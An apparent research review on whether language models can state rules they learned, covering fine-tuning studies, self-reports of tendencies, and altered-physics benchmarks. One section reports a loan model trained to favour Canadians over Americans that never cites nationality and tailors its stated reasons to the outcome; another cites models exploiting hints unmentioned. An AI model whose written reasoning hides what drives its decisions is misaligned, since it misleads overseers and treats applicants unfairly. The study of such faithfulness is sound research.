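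Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 passed 90% accuracy on ordinary lists for only five of the 29 templates, and neither clearer prompts nor a chain of thought helped much. After fine-tuning it, the researchers kept the ten templates on which it made no mistakes and trained it further until it also passed 90% on altered lists for all ten. They then had it write the rule in 200 problems, and it got none right. After training on written rules from the other templates, it wrote at least one correct rule for only three of the ten, and its accuracy exceeded 15% for only one. It did better at choosing between two rules, scoring above 50% on six templates before any training in that task and on nine afterwards.

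The prompts still contained 32 labelled examples, and fine-tuning had taught GPT-3 to apply a template to whichever word the examples featured. So this was not simply a failure to report a rule stored in the weights. GPT-3 had enough evidence to work out the rule, since a person could work out even the hardest one from 16 examples.

GPT-3 may not have followed the intended rules exactly, either. In one check, the researchers left one kind of alteration at a time out of training, then tested the model on it. When they left out Markdown formatting, accuracy on lists with that formatting passed 90% for only three of the ten templates. Accuracy passed 90% for six templates when they left out inserted spaces, and for all ten when they left out a third kind of alteration. The model had evidently learned some alterations one by one instead of a rule that covered them all, so "contains the word 'lizard'"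 only approximately describes its behaviour.

Sherburn and colleagues did most of this work by June 2023. Newer models can do much more with examples in a prompt. For example, o1 worked out the rules governing sounds in invented languages from forty words of each language. The closest recent evidence on how stating such a rule relates to using it comes from text games.

In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models and people played games whose rules they had to discover. Across 48 combinations of model and task, models that stated the rules better also tended to finish the tasks more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. The researchers point out that a model might succeed without inferring a rule, for example by retrieving similar cases it has already seen. Part of the correlation may also arise because more capable models are better at both stating rules and finishing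 tasks. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), some models learned to sort objects by a logical rule about as well as people did, but accurate sorting doesn't show that a model can state the rule.

### Facts and functions scattered through training data

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, removed the examples from the prompt and instead fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". A statement might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, but none identified City 50337 as Paris. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no single distance would identify the place, and added noise so that the model couldn't match the figures to distances it had memorised.

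After fine-tuning the model on about 5,000 statements per place, the researchers asked it which city each name stood for. The prompt contained none of the statements, and the model had to answer without a chain of thought. Ten fine-tuned copies named the right city 56% of the time on average. The model could also use the information to answer other questions. When asked which food was common in City 50337, with dishes from neighbouring countries as alternatives, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

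The model's distance predictions were less consistent with its answers. They were off by 283 km on average for cities more than 2,000 km from the unknown place, and by more for closer cities. The researchers think the model had trouble producing distances shorter than those in its training data. So a model can correctly state that City 50337 is Paris and still misjudge how far it is from cities near Paris.

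Another task involved rules in the stricter sense. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs of 19 functions, such as x + 14 and the remainder when x is divided by 2. Each function had a meaningless six-letter name. The model then had to write each function's definition in Python, although no training example had contained one. It could do this for most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones that combine multiplication and addition. In a separate run, it also did well on functions with large constants, such as x + 883, which probably appeared rarely in its earlier training.

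A model that answers "x + 14" to every such question will be right about one function without having learned anything. The researchers therefore compared two probabilities:

P("x + 14" when the question names the function x + 14)

P("x + 14" when the question names one of the other functions), averaged over those functions

If a model ignores the name when it picks among the 19 definitions, both probabilities average 1/19, or about 5%, over the whole set. The first can be reliably higher than the second only if the model has linked names to definitions. The same comparison matters for the cities, because "Paris" is an obvious guess for an unnamed city.

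The other tasks had more mixed results. In one, the model saw outputs from two unnamed functions and had to pick the pair from a list. It did better than the baseline but was often wrong. In another, it had to learn from individual coin flips whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' answers were not very accurate, but models trained on the 80% coin gave more probability to the answer "0.8" than models trained on the 70% coin. From this difference alone, the researchers could identify the coin used to train 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

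GPT-3.5 did worse on all five tasks with the examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning. With up to 200 examples, it essentially failed on the city and coin tasks. The comparison is uneven, because fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples and the model could not reason in writing about the ones in its prompt. But if GPT-3.5 could not work out the city from 200 distances in its prompt, it probably didn't do so after fine-tuning by recalling distances when asked. The researchers infer that it had identified the city during training.

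### Tendencies and preferences

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) asked models about their own tendencies instead of facts about a city. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) used examples of choices to fine-tune models to seek or avoid risk. The models then reported the new tendency with significant accuracy, although neither the examples nor the prompt had described it.

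Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. They trained Gemma 2 9B to make risky economic decisions, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller, certain one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write insecure code, and Gemma 2 27B to play a game in which it had to get its partner to say "ring" or "spring" without saying the word itself. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that matched the training.

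All of the answers about risk fitted the training, as did 82% of those about code. For the secret words, the figures were 72% for "ring" and 68% for "spring". The answer to a question with two options is much easier to guess than the name of a city, so the first two results need a comparison, and the researchers provide a rough one. When they changed a model's activations in the way that risk training would, only about 20% of its answers about code fitted the insecure-code training. With the two behaviours swapped, the figure was about 10%. The accurate answers therefore depended on training in the particular behaviour.

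Plunkett and colleagues made guessing much harder by using 100 invented decision-makers with random preferences. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each decision involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher total:

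total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here w is the weight of an attribute and a is the option's value on it, put on a common scale. In an invented example, only two attributes matter to Macbeth, floor area with a weight of 60 and ceiling height with a weight of −40. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 54 − 20 = 34, and one with values of 0.7 and 0.1 scores 42 − 4 = 38. Macbeth chooses the second condo, which is smaller and has a lower ceiling, a choice common sense would not predict.

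The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights. To see what the models had learned, the researchers collected 5,000 new choices from each model and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best fit those choices. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models then reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models did not state a choice in these conversations, so they couldn't infer the weights from one.

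The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about what people like in a condo explains almost none of the accuracy. Still, a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, so a user who relied on these reports would often mispredict the model's choices. Further training on correct reports raised both correlations to about 0.75.

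Plunkett and colleagues describe their results as evidence that models can report internal processes, but the experiment shows only that the reports partly match the models' behaviour. Logistic regression summarises a model's choices, and a network could make the same choices without ever computing a weighted sum. The experiment therefore did not test whether the reports match the mechanism that produces the choices. The researchers also say that they did not test for introspection, and that training the models on the choices may have made their reports accurate as a side effect.

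### Games, tables and the likeliest rule

Two preliminary reports on an online forum are less encouraging. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on four tasks that a model can learn to solve in a single forward pass, with no written reasoning. They then asked the models to justify their answers and, for every task except chess, to explain the rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the correct rules, graded the explanations.

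The easiest task was to sort four to eight numbers in increasing order. In another, the prompt contained one table that matched Greek letters to numbers and a second that matched numbers to colours. Given two letters, the model had to subtract the smaller number from the larger and answer with the colour that matched the result. If α was 9, δ was 4 and the colour for 5 was green, the correct answer for α and δ was "green". The instructions never mentioned subtraction, and the tables changed every time, so the model had to learn that step from the training examples. The other two tasks were chess puzzles and Hot Square Capture, a game the researchers invented. Each player moves one piece around a four-by-four board, and can capture the other piece only when moving from a "hot" square, whose column and row numbers add up to an even number.

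Both models got better at all the tasks, but their explanations of chess and Hot Square Capture did not improve with their play. They made up reasons that contradicted the rules, such as that the square between the two pieces had to be hot. They could usually explain the sorting rule, although they sometimes claimed to have sorted the numbers alphabetically.

The success with sorting may be weak evidence of self-knowledge, because increasing order is the first rule anyone would guess. The researchers found this problem in a variant of the table task in which the model had to add the two numbers. After training, the model often stated the rule correctly, but it had guessed addition about as often before training. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model says "add the numbers" in 40% of its answers before training and 42% afterwards. Its explanations after training are correct 42% of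 the time, but only two percentage points of that could be due to what it learned.

This objection applies to any test in which the right rule is also the most likely guess. It is weak against the experiments with random weights or nameless functions, because the researchers measured how often a model would be right without having learned the rule. A single question about whether a model prefers risk or safety is more open to it.

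Another possible explanation for the failures is that the models never learned the rules. Performance often dropped when the researchers changed a task slightly, for example by asking a model to insert a new number into a sorted list. A model that has learned a narrow routine for one kind of prompt has no general rule to report. The long training on chess also damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess, so their poor explanations of particular moves may not show a lack of self-knowledge.

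In a further experiment, the researchers let the models reason in writing about Hot Square Capture and rewarded them for good moves. This method, reinforcement learning, strengthens whatever output earns a reward. Both models learned to play, but their written reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible. Even after training, gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it didn't know the rules.

### A loan officer that never cites nationality

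The other forum report, *Do models say what they learn?*, tested a rule that any model could put into words. The report describes itself as incomplete and below publication standard. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct received descriptions of loan applicants, listing their age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. It had to write out its reasoning and then recommend "approve" or "reject". During reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

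The model learned the nationality bias within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applicants, about 99.5% of its recommendations followed nationality, yet it never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly where it repeated the applicant's details.

The model instead gave reasons that changed to suit the outcome. In one pair of applications, a 65-year-old administrator earned $63,265 a year and spent $64,355. When he was Canadian, the model described the shortfall as a minor concern and the loan as small compared with his income. When he was American, it described the same shortfall as a sign of financial strain and the same loan as a significant portion of his income.

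The researchers also tried rules based on other attributes, some of which a loan officer might properly consider, such as education or occupation. The model learned nearly all of these rules but usually did not cite the attribute. When it had to approve only applicants with a negative net income, it discussed income, but it described small surpluses as too thin to support a loan and deficits as negligible. A judge that looks at one response at a time would count this as citing the right factor, although the model's reasoning for some applicants contradicted its reasoning for others.

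The researchers tested whether the written reasoning affected the decision by taking 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality and changing the applicant's nationality in the prompt while keeping the reasoning the same. About 85% of the recommendations did not change, which suggests that the model relied mostly on its written reasoning when it made the recommendation, even though nationality had shaped that reasoning. A reader of the report argued that the model may have reached a decision before writing the reasons, then used them as a convenient record of it. When the researchers let the model continue reasoning after the change, the unchanged share fell to 75%, so the existing reasoning did not always determine the recommendation.

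The experiment shows that a model's reasoning can leave out the factor that determines its decisions. The model may still have been able to name that factor, because the researchers assessed only its reasoning before each recommendation, whereas Betley and colleagues asked their models directly about the trained behaviour. The loan model's instructions told it to judge whether the applicant would repay, which called for financial reasons. As a chat model, it may also have learned in earlier training to avoid justifying a decision by nationality, as the researchers acknowledge.

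Reinforcement learning put little pressure on the model to change, because it rewarded the right recommendation whatever the reasoning, and it can only strengthen reasoning that the model already sometimes produces. Consistent with this, the model tended to cite an attribute more often after training if citing it had correlated with correct answers beforehand, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that models trained this way can exploit misleading hints without mentioning them.

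### Why some models can state what they learned

The studies of fine-tuned models differ in several ways at once, so their results cannot isolate a single cause.

| Study | What the model learned | Models | Training | Could it state what it learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | Cities, functions, coins | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Examples of correct outputs | Often, if it was simple |
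| Bozoukov and colleagues | Broad tendencies and a secret word | Gemma 9B and 27B, Qwen 32B | Examples of the behaviour | Mostly |
| Plunkett and colleagues | 500 random weights | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Examples of choices | In part |
| *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* | Sorting, table lookup, two games | Llama 8B and gpt-oss-20b | Correct outputs, and rewards for one game | Only sorting, and perhaps by guessing |
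| *Do models say what they learn?* | A bias by one attribute | Qwen 7B | Rewards | Rarely did so unprompted |

Model size probably matters. Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on four tasks, and GPT-4 was better at stating what it had learned on all four, although on three it was no better at the training task itself. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 9B, which is barely larger than Llama 8B and less than half the size of gpt-oss-20b, answered every question about its appetite for risk in line with its training.

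The results don't divide neatly by training method either. All the clear successes came from training on examples, and the loan model learned from rewards. But Llama and gpt-oss-20b failed to explain Hot Square Capture after both kinds of training.

The kind of rule seems to merit the most attention. A tendency such as seeking risk can affect every answer a model gives, and Bozoukov and colleagues found a simple mechanism that would explain why. They replaced the whole effect of fine-tuning with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers v that they added to the activations h at one layer:

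h_steered = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the vector v, which is the same whatever the prompt contains. With a vector trained for the purpose, the share of answers that fitted the behaviour was 100% for risk, 87% for insecure code, 66% for "ring" and 61% for "spring", about the same as after fine-tuning. This work extends *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), which traced similar effects to a constant vector.

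If the same vector pushes a model towards choosing the risky lottery and towards saying "risk" when someone asks about its preferences, its report will be accurate without the model having inspected anything. This explanation also fits the finding that models could name a city or a simple function, if training mainly directed them to a concept they already had, such as Paris or adding 14.

A constant push is less useful for a rule that depends on the details of each case. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that models are worse at reporting a learned behaviour when it appears only after a particular trigger in the prompt. In Hot Square Capture, the right move depends on the position of both pieces, and no familiar word describes the capture rule. A reader of the forum report on games offered a related explanation, that someone who picks the riskier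 lottery is probably a risk-seeker, so a model trained on such choices may come to write as that kind of person. Training on the table task suggests no such character, because hardly anyone turns symbols into numbers and subtracts them.

These explanations fit most of the results, but some better than others. Plunkett's 500 weights do not correspond to familiar traits and differ between decision-makers, yet GPT-4o reported them with some accuracy. A single vector for a general tendency could not produce those reports, but separate changes that respond to words such as "Macbeth" and "condo" might.

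Researchers could make a better comparison by training copies of the same model, by the same method, on rules that differ only in kind. One copy could learn to always take the risky option, and another to take it only when the two rewards differ by an even number. The researchers would check that each copy follows its rule on new kinds of prompts, then ask both copies and the untrained model to state the rule. If both copies followed their rules equally reliably but only the first could state its rule, the difference could not be due to model size or training method. For the loan model, researchers would only need to add a direct question about which attribute decides its recommendations.

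## Can chat models state a physical law and then predict by it?

Physics allows a stricter test of an explanation than grammar or poetry, because a stated law yields numbers. A chat model that gives Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, should also predict that a push of 6 newtons makes a 2-kilogram block speed up by 3 metres per second every second. But getting both right proves little when the law is this well known, because a model could recite the law from its training text and solve the problem by following a familiar pattern, without using the law it stated.

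Researchers can separate the two by changing the law. Suppose force equals mass times speed, so that the same push immediately makes the block move at a constant 3 metres per second. In ten seconds the block covers 30 metres, whereas under Newton's law it would cover 150, starting from rest. Textbooks don't work through problems under this altered law, and a model that reverts to Newton's law will get a recognisably different number.

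### Three worlds with altered laws

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) reports this kind of test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model read 10 to 12 everyday-language observations from an unfamiliar world and had to work out rules that explained them all. No prompt stated the law or named the world.

In the easiest world, force equals mass times speed (F = mv). The model reads, for example, that a block under a steady pull moves at a constant speed, stops as soon as the pull ends, and moves twice as fast when pulled twice as hard. A stone released from a moving hand drops straight down.

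The next world follows Aristotle's physics. Heavy things fall faster than light ones, a cart stops when nobody pushes it, smoke and flame rise on their own, and the Sun and stars follow separate rules. These ideas appear in the models' training data, but mostly in passages that explain why Aristotle was wrong.

Zhang built the hardest world, Decay World, around a single invented rule: every quantity that an observer can measure directly loses 1% of its value per second. The swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup of water, the spin of a top and the radius of an orbit all shrink at this rate, without friction or any other cause. The model has to derive the rate from three measurements. In one of them, the swing of a weight on a spring shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, which gives

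(3.7 / 10)^(1/100) ≈ 0.99 per second

A trial had four stages, each in a new session:

1. Induction: the model reads the observations and writes a set of rules.
2. Formulation: it rewrites its rules so that someone else could apply them, with definitions and limits.
3. Prediction: it applies the rewritten rules to five new situations.
4. Review: it rereads its three earlier answers and looks for mistakes.

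Only the final text of an answer carried over between stages, without the reasoning behind it. At the prediction stage the model had its own rewritten rules and the new situations, but not the observations, so this stage tests fairly directly whether a model can predict by a law it has stated.

Zhang also banned certain words from the induction stage, to stop the models from reusing standard physics. For the F = mv world, the banned words were "velocity", "acceleration", "inertia", "momentum", "mass", "gravity", "friction" and "energy", along with physicists' names and the equation F = ma. A model failed even if it used a banned word only to deny that the concept applied, so it had to write "the pace does not increase" instead of "there is no acceleration". A model could therefore fail this stage because of its wording even if its rule was correct.

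To pass a trial, a model had to pass the first two stages and get all five predictions right. In the first two worlds, its rules also had to be well organised, which meant that there were not too many of them and that they did not repeat each other, could be traced to observations, and referred to one another where one followed from another. Zhang set the criteria before collecting any data.

### Where the models failed

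Each of the three models had five trials in each world. Together, the models passed 6 of the 15 trials in the F = mv world, 6 in Aristotle's world and none in Decay World. The table gives each model's passes out of five for each world.

| World | Model | Stating the rules | Rewriting them | All five predictions | Organisation | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
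| F = mv | GPT-5.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| F = mv | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Aristotle | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Aristotle | GPT-5.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Aristotle | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Decay World | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | not judged | 0 |
| Decay World | GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | not judged | 0 |
| Decay World | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 1 | not judged | 0 |

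In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 stated the right rules and made the right predictions every time. It failed three trials only because its rules were repetitive or poorly connected. Organisation also depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.5 failed this criterion in every trial until Zhang added a paragraph asking for the smallest possible set of rules. If we drop the organisation requirement, which Decay World never had, the pass rates become 9, 6 and 0 out of 15. So the first two worlds were not equally hard, even though their original totals were equal.

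Claude lost two trials in the F = mv world because it dropped or distorted a rule when rewriting it, although it had earlier stated the rule correctly. Gemini went wrong at an earlier stage, when, according to Zhang, it reintroduced F = ma in four of its five inductions.

This is hard to reconcile with Gemini's predictions, which were all correct in three of those four trials. Ordinary physics would have given different answers to the questions that call for a ratio:

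| Question | F = mv | Ordinary physics |
|---|---|---|
| How far does a steadily pushed block get in 20 seconds, compared with 10? | Twice as far | Four times as far |
| How long does a stone take to fall from a tower twice as tall? | Twice as long | About 1.4 times as long |
| How long does a block twice as heavy take to cover the same distance? | Twice as long | About 1.4 times as long |

None of the models gave the wrong ratio in 45 such predictions. Gemini's only source for the altered law at this stage was its own rewritten rules, so they must have contained most of the law. They may have failed because Gemini used a banned word or left out one of the six points that the judges required. In this world, the three models failed on the rules in a total of six trials, and in five of those every prediction was correct. So a failed explanation was poor evidence that a model couldn't predict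 in this world, much as a correct definition was poor evidence that a model could use a concept.

Some of the failures in Aristotle's world are clear. Gemini left the flight of an arrow out of its rules and then predicted that an arrow would fall straight down as soon as it left the bow, although one observation describes an arrow flying on for many paces. Other failures depended on wording. Claude called some bodies "denser", which Zhang counted as bringing in the modern concept of density. In another answer, Claude promised not to assume that a feather falls just like an iron ball, and the promise counted against it because it showed that Claude knew the modern result.

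A few of the expected answers also go beyond the observations. A model asked about a feather in an airless chamber was supposed to reply that such a chamber cannot exist, as Aristotle held. Claude lost the point for predicting that the feather would fall, though none of the twelve observations rules out an empty chamber. For the arrow, the expected answer was that air displaced at the front rushes round and pushes from behind, which the observations don't suggest either. These questions partly test whether a model has recognised Aristotle and remembers the rest of his theory, and altered worlds are meant to exclude that kind of recall.

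### The right direction and the wrong number

Decay World produced the most striking errors. Each trial included four predictions of a quantity, 60 in all. The models always got the direction of change right and never predicted, for example, that a flywheel would speed up. But they got the size of the change wrong in 23 of the 60 predictions. Most often, the model named the steady decay correctly but then applied the loss of 1% a second to an unmentioned energy instead of the measured quantity.

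An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a ball moves at 10 metres per second. If its speed loses 1% a second, its speed after ten seconds is

10 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.04

In ordinary physics, the energy of a moving ball is proportional to the square of its speed. If the energy loses 1% a second, a share of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 remains after ten seconds, and the speed is

10 × √0.904 ≈ 9.51

The speed then falls by only about half a percent per second. The discrepancy grows with time, as three of Zhang's questions show. The answers in the last column were calculated for this report in the same way.

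| Situation | If the measured quantity decays | If energy decays |
|---|---|---|
| A pendulum released at 10°, after 30 seconds | 7.4° | 8.6° |
| A flywheel at 200 radians per second, after 100 seconds | 73 | 121 |
| Sealed tea at 400 K, after 60 seconds | 219 K | 219 K |

The tea question cannot reveal this mistake, because temperature is roughly proportional to thermal energy, so both methods give the same answer. It could still detect a model that stops the cooling at room temperature, since 219 K is about −54 °C.

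The observations rule out the energy version, under which the swing of the weight on the spring would have shrunk to 6.05 cm after 100 seconds, not the observed 3.7 cm. A model could have checked this at the induction stage, but at the prediction stage it no longer had the measurements and had to rely on its rules. In three trials, two by Claude and one by GPT-5.5, the rules passed both times but at least one prediction was still wrong. These are the study's clearest cases of a model stating a law and then not predicting by it.

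The rules were also worse than in the F = mv world. Eight of the 15 inductions failed, most often (in four cases) because the model described how each system decays without saying that a single rate governs them all. Zhang had expected the models to fail mainly by putting energy into their rules, but this happened only once. The models mostly left energy out of their stated rules and then used it in their calculations, so someone who had read only the rules would not have expected the numbers they produced.

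Zhang attributes the wrong numbers to the need to apply one rule across mechanics, heat, rotation and orbits. That may be part of the reason, but the questions about the two worlds differed in the difficulty of the calculation as well as in the range of physics. Those about Decay World required compounding a percentage loss over as many as 100 seconds, while those about the F = mv world required only doubling.

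Decay World may not be consistent, either. A marble's orbital radius and speed are both directly measurable, so both should lose 1% a second. But Zhang leaves gravity unchanged, and under ordinary gravity a marble in a smaller circular orbit moves faster. If a model applies the decay to the marble's speed, like a faint drag, and works out the radius by ordinary mechanics, an orbit of 1 metre shrinks to about 0.30 metres in a minute, while the official answer is 0.55. The answer of 0.30 contradicts the model's own rules if they say that the radius loses 1% a second. If the rules were less explicit, it would be a reasonable attempt to make the world consistent.

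### Models that check their own work, and each other's

When a trial contained an error in the rules or predictions, the model's review usually reported no error. Zhang found this in 5 of 6 such trials in the F = mv world, 7 of 9 in Aristotle's world and 10 of 15 in Decay World.

Some of these misses are understandable. The model was asked whether it had used any concepts that the observations didn't imply, but the review prompt contained its three earlier answers and apparently not the observations. The model therefore couldn't check its rules against the observations and had to rely on the information about them in those rules.

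This excuse doesn't cover mistakes in prediction, because the model could see both the rules and the predictions, and one of the five review questions was whether any prediction failed to follow from the rules. In five trials, across Aristotle's world and Decay World, the rules had passed both times and only the predictions were wrong. The review missed the error in all five. One of these was Claude's feather in the airless chamber, where the model arguably had no error to report. But three were in Decay World, where it could have repeated the calculation.

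In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), models proposed formulas for scientific data, including data generated from altered versions of published formulas. They often failed to choose the best law from their own candidates. They also had difficulty finding formulas that both fitted the data and made scientific sense.

The models that judged the answers also had problems. Zhang had a Claude model and a GPT model mark every answer separately, with a human to settle disputes if they disagreed on more than 25% of the answers in a world. They disagreed more than that in all three worlds. The table gives the share of disputes in which each judge agreed with the human, counting only disputes over content in the first round that a human checked for each world.

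| World | Disputed verdicts | Claude judge | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | 17 | 18% | 82% |
| F = mv | 12 | 83% | 17% |
| Decay World | 18 | 67% | 33% |

If Zhang had used only one judge, the results would have depended on which one, and a judge's success in one world would not have predicted its success in the next. In Decay World, the GPT judge often made mistakes about the banned words. It sometimes reported a banned word that wasn't in the answer, and more often flagged a word that was in the answer but not on the list. Sixteen of its 18 disputed verdicts had one of these faults. Since it agreed with the human in six of the 18 disputes, at least four of its verdicts must have been right for a bad reason. A text search for the listed words and their variants would have prevented most of these errors.

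The human check covered only the verdicts on which the judges disagreed, so it would have missed any error that both judges made. The study has a single author, so the person who designed the worlds presumably also settled the disputes. Claude and GPT were used as judges and were also among the models tested, while Gemini, which did worst overall, was not represented among the judges. The human check limits any favouritism, but Zhang did not measure it.

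Five trials per model in each world are too few to rank the models. A model with a 50% chance of passing each trial would pass one or none of the five almost a fifth of the time. The wrong numbers in Decay World are firmer evidence because they are based on 60 predictions with definite answers. However, the predictions within a trial are not independent, because they all come from the same set of rules.

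### Laws that models must find by experiment

Zhang gave the models a fixed list of observations, while other researchers let models choose their own experiments in a simulation. In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) altered well-known laws from 12 areas of physics to create 324 tasks. The changes keep the units of each equation consistent, as *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) explains. A model succeeds mainly by producing an equation algebraically equivalent to the hidden one, such as 2F = 6ma when the hidden law is F = 3ma.

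This tests whether the model can state the law as a formula. An equation that predicts well but has the wrong form fails, and the model doesn't have to explain the law in words. The best models succeeded on about 30% of the complex tasks, and even slight noise in the measurements halved their performance. Zheng and colleagues also found that giving the stronger models a tool for running code could make them perform worse, because they settled too early for an inferior formula. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) addresses memorised physics differently, by varying how much prior knowledge about each problem the model is given.

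In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) scored explanation and prediction separately. They built 22 simulated worlds of moving particles with unusual laws. In one, a force periodically switches between attraction and repulsion. Others contain invisible particles or extra dimensions. The model places test particles, chooses when to measure them and receives slightly noisy positions. After several rounds, it submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move.

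Software compares the program's predictions with the paths of new particles. The error is the average squared distance from the true positions, divided by the variance of those positions, which makes worlds of different sizes comparable. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation against a list of points written by people. To pass a world, a model needs a prediction error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Eleven models each made five attempts at every world, and the table shows four of those models.

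| Model | Average explanation score | Typical prediction error | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |

Wiemann and colleagues emphasise that the best predictor, GPT-5.5, was not the best explainer, but this ranking could be due to chance because the two leaders' explanation scores differ by only 0.02 and each has a standard error of 0.03. GPT-5.5's own results are more convincing evidence of a gap between prediction and explanation. Its typical prediction error was 50 times smaller than the limit, yet it passed a world on barely a fifth of its attempts. Unless the average masks very large errors in a few worlds, most of its failures must have come from its explanations.

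The program a model submits may contain up to five adjustable numbers, which software fits to the data before the test. A flexible formula can therefore predict well without having the form of the true law. GPT-5.5 seems to have relied partly on this. After four rounds of experiments, its explanations stopped improving but its predictions continued to get better. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then adjust its numbers. Claude Opus 4.7's explanations kept improving up to the largest number of rounds tested.

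Most failures occurred in worlds with something hidden, such as an extra kind of particle. The models often hadn't run the experiments that would have revealed it. For instance, a model that measures at too few moments will not discover that a force varies over time. In these cases the explanation is wrong because the model lacks evidence, which is a different problem from having the right rule but calculating with another.

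The model that came first and the judge of the explanations were both Claude models. Wiemann and colleagues point out that the judge preferred GPT-5.5's explanations to Claude Opus 4.7's when both had only two, four or eight rounds. This makes simple favouritism unlikely, though a second judge would have been better. Zhang's experience with judges is another reason to be cautious about the exact scores.

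Zhang told the models that physics might be different, as did Wiemann and colleagues, and this gave the models a reason to expect an altered law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) adds a control scene, a room with three movable balls and ordinary physics. In 14 other scenes, one physical law of that room is changed. The control can show whether a model claims to find an altered law where there is none.

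### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict extremely well without having learned a law. Kepler could predict the positions of the planets from the shapes of their orbits decades before Newton explained those shapes by a law of gravitation that also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

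A transformer, the type of network behind most chat models, was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its tokens were planets' coordinates instead of pieces of words, and it had 109 million parameters, far fewer than a typical chat model. It predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from simply repeating the planet's last position.

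The researchers developed an inductive bias probe to find out what the network had learned. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to infer some rules rather than others when several fit the examples. Someone who thinks in Newtonian terms will generalise from a few examples in a way that depends on masses, positions and velocities. The probe tests whether a network does the same when it learns something new.

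The method is easiest to follow in one of the paper's simpler cases, a walker on a line of five positions who starts at the left end. The moves "right, right, left" and the single move "right" both take the walker to the second position. The researchers randomly label each position 0 or 1, fine-tune a copy of a network on a small number of labelled sequences, and look at the labels it gives to new ones. If the network treats sequences of moves as positions, it should give those two sequences the same label, whichever label that is. Repeating this with many random labellings yields two scores:

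respecting state = P(same label | same position)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different positions)

Both scores are necessary because a network that labels everything 0 gets a perfect first score but a zero on the second. The researchers then rescale the scores so that 1 is the best possible result.

Planets don't have a short list of possible positions, so the researchers used a continuous version. They made 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of a planet's state (the relevant masses and the relative positions and velocities). They fine-tuned a copy of the orbit network on each dataset and compared it with an oracle, a simple model that received the state directly. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones, so the network evidently wasn't generalising from the state that Newtonian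 mechanics uses.

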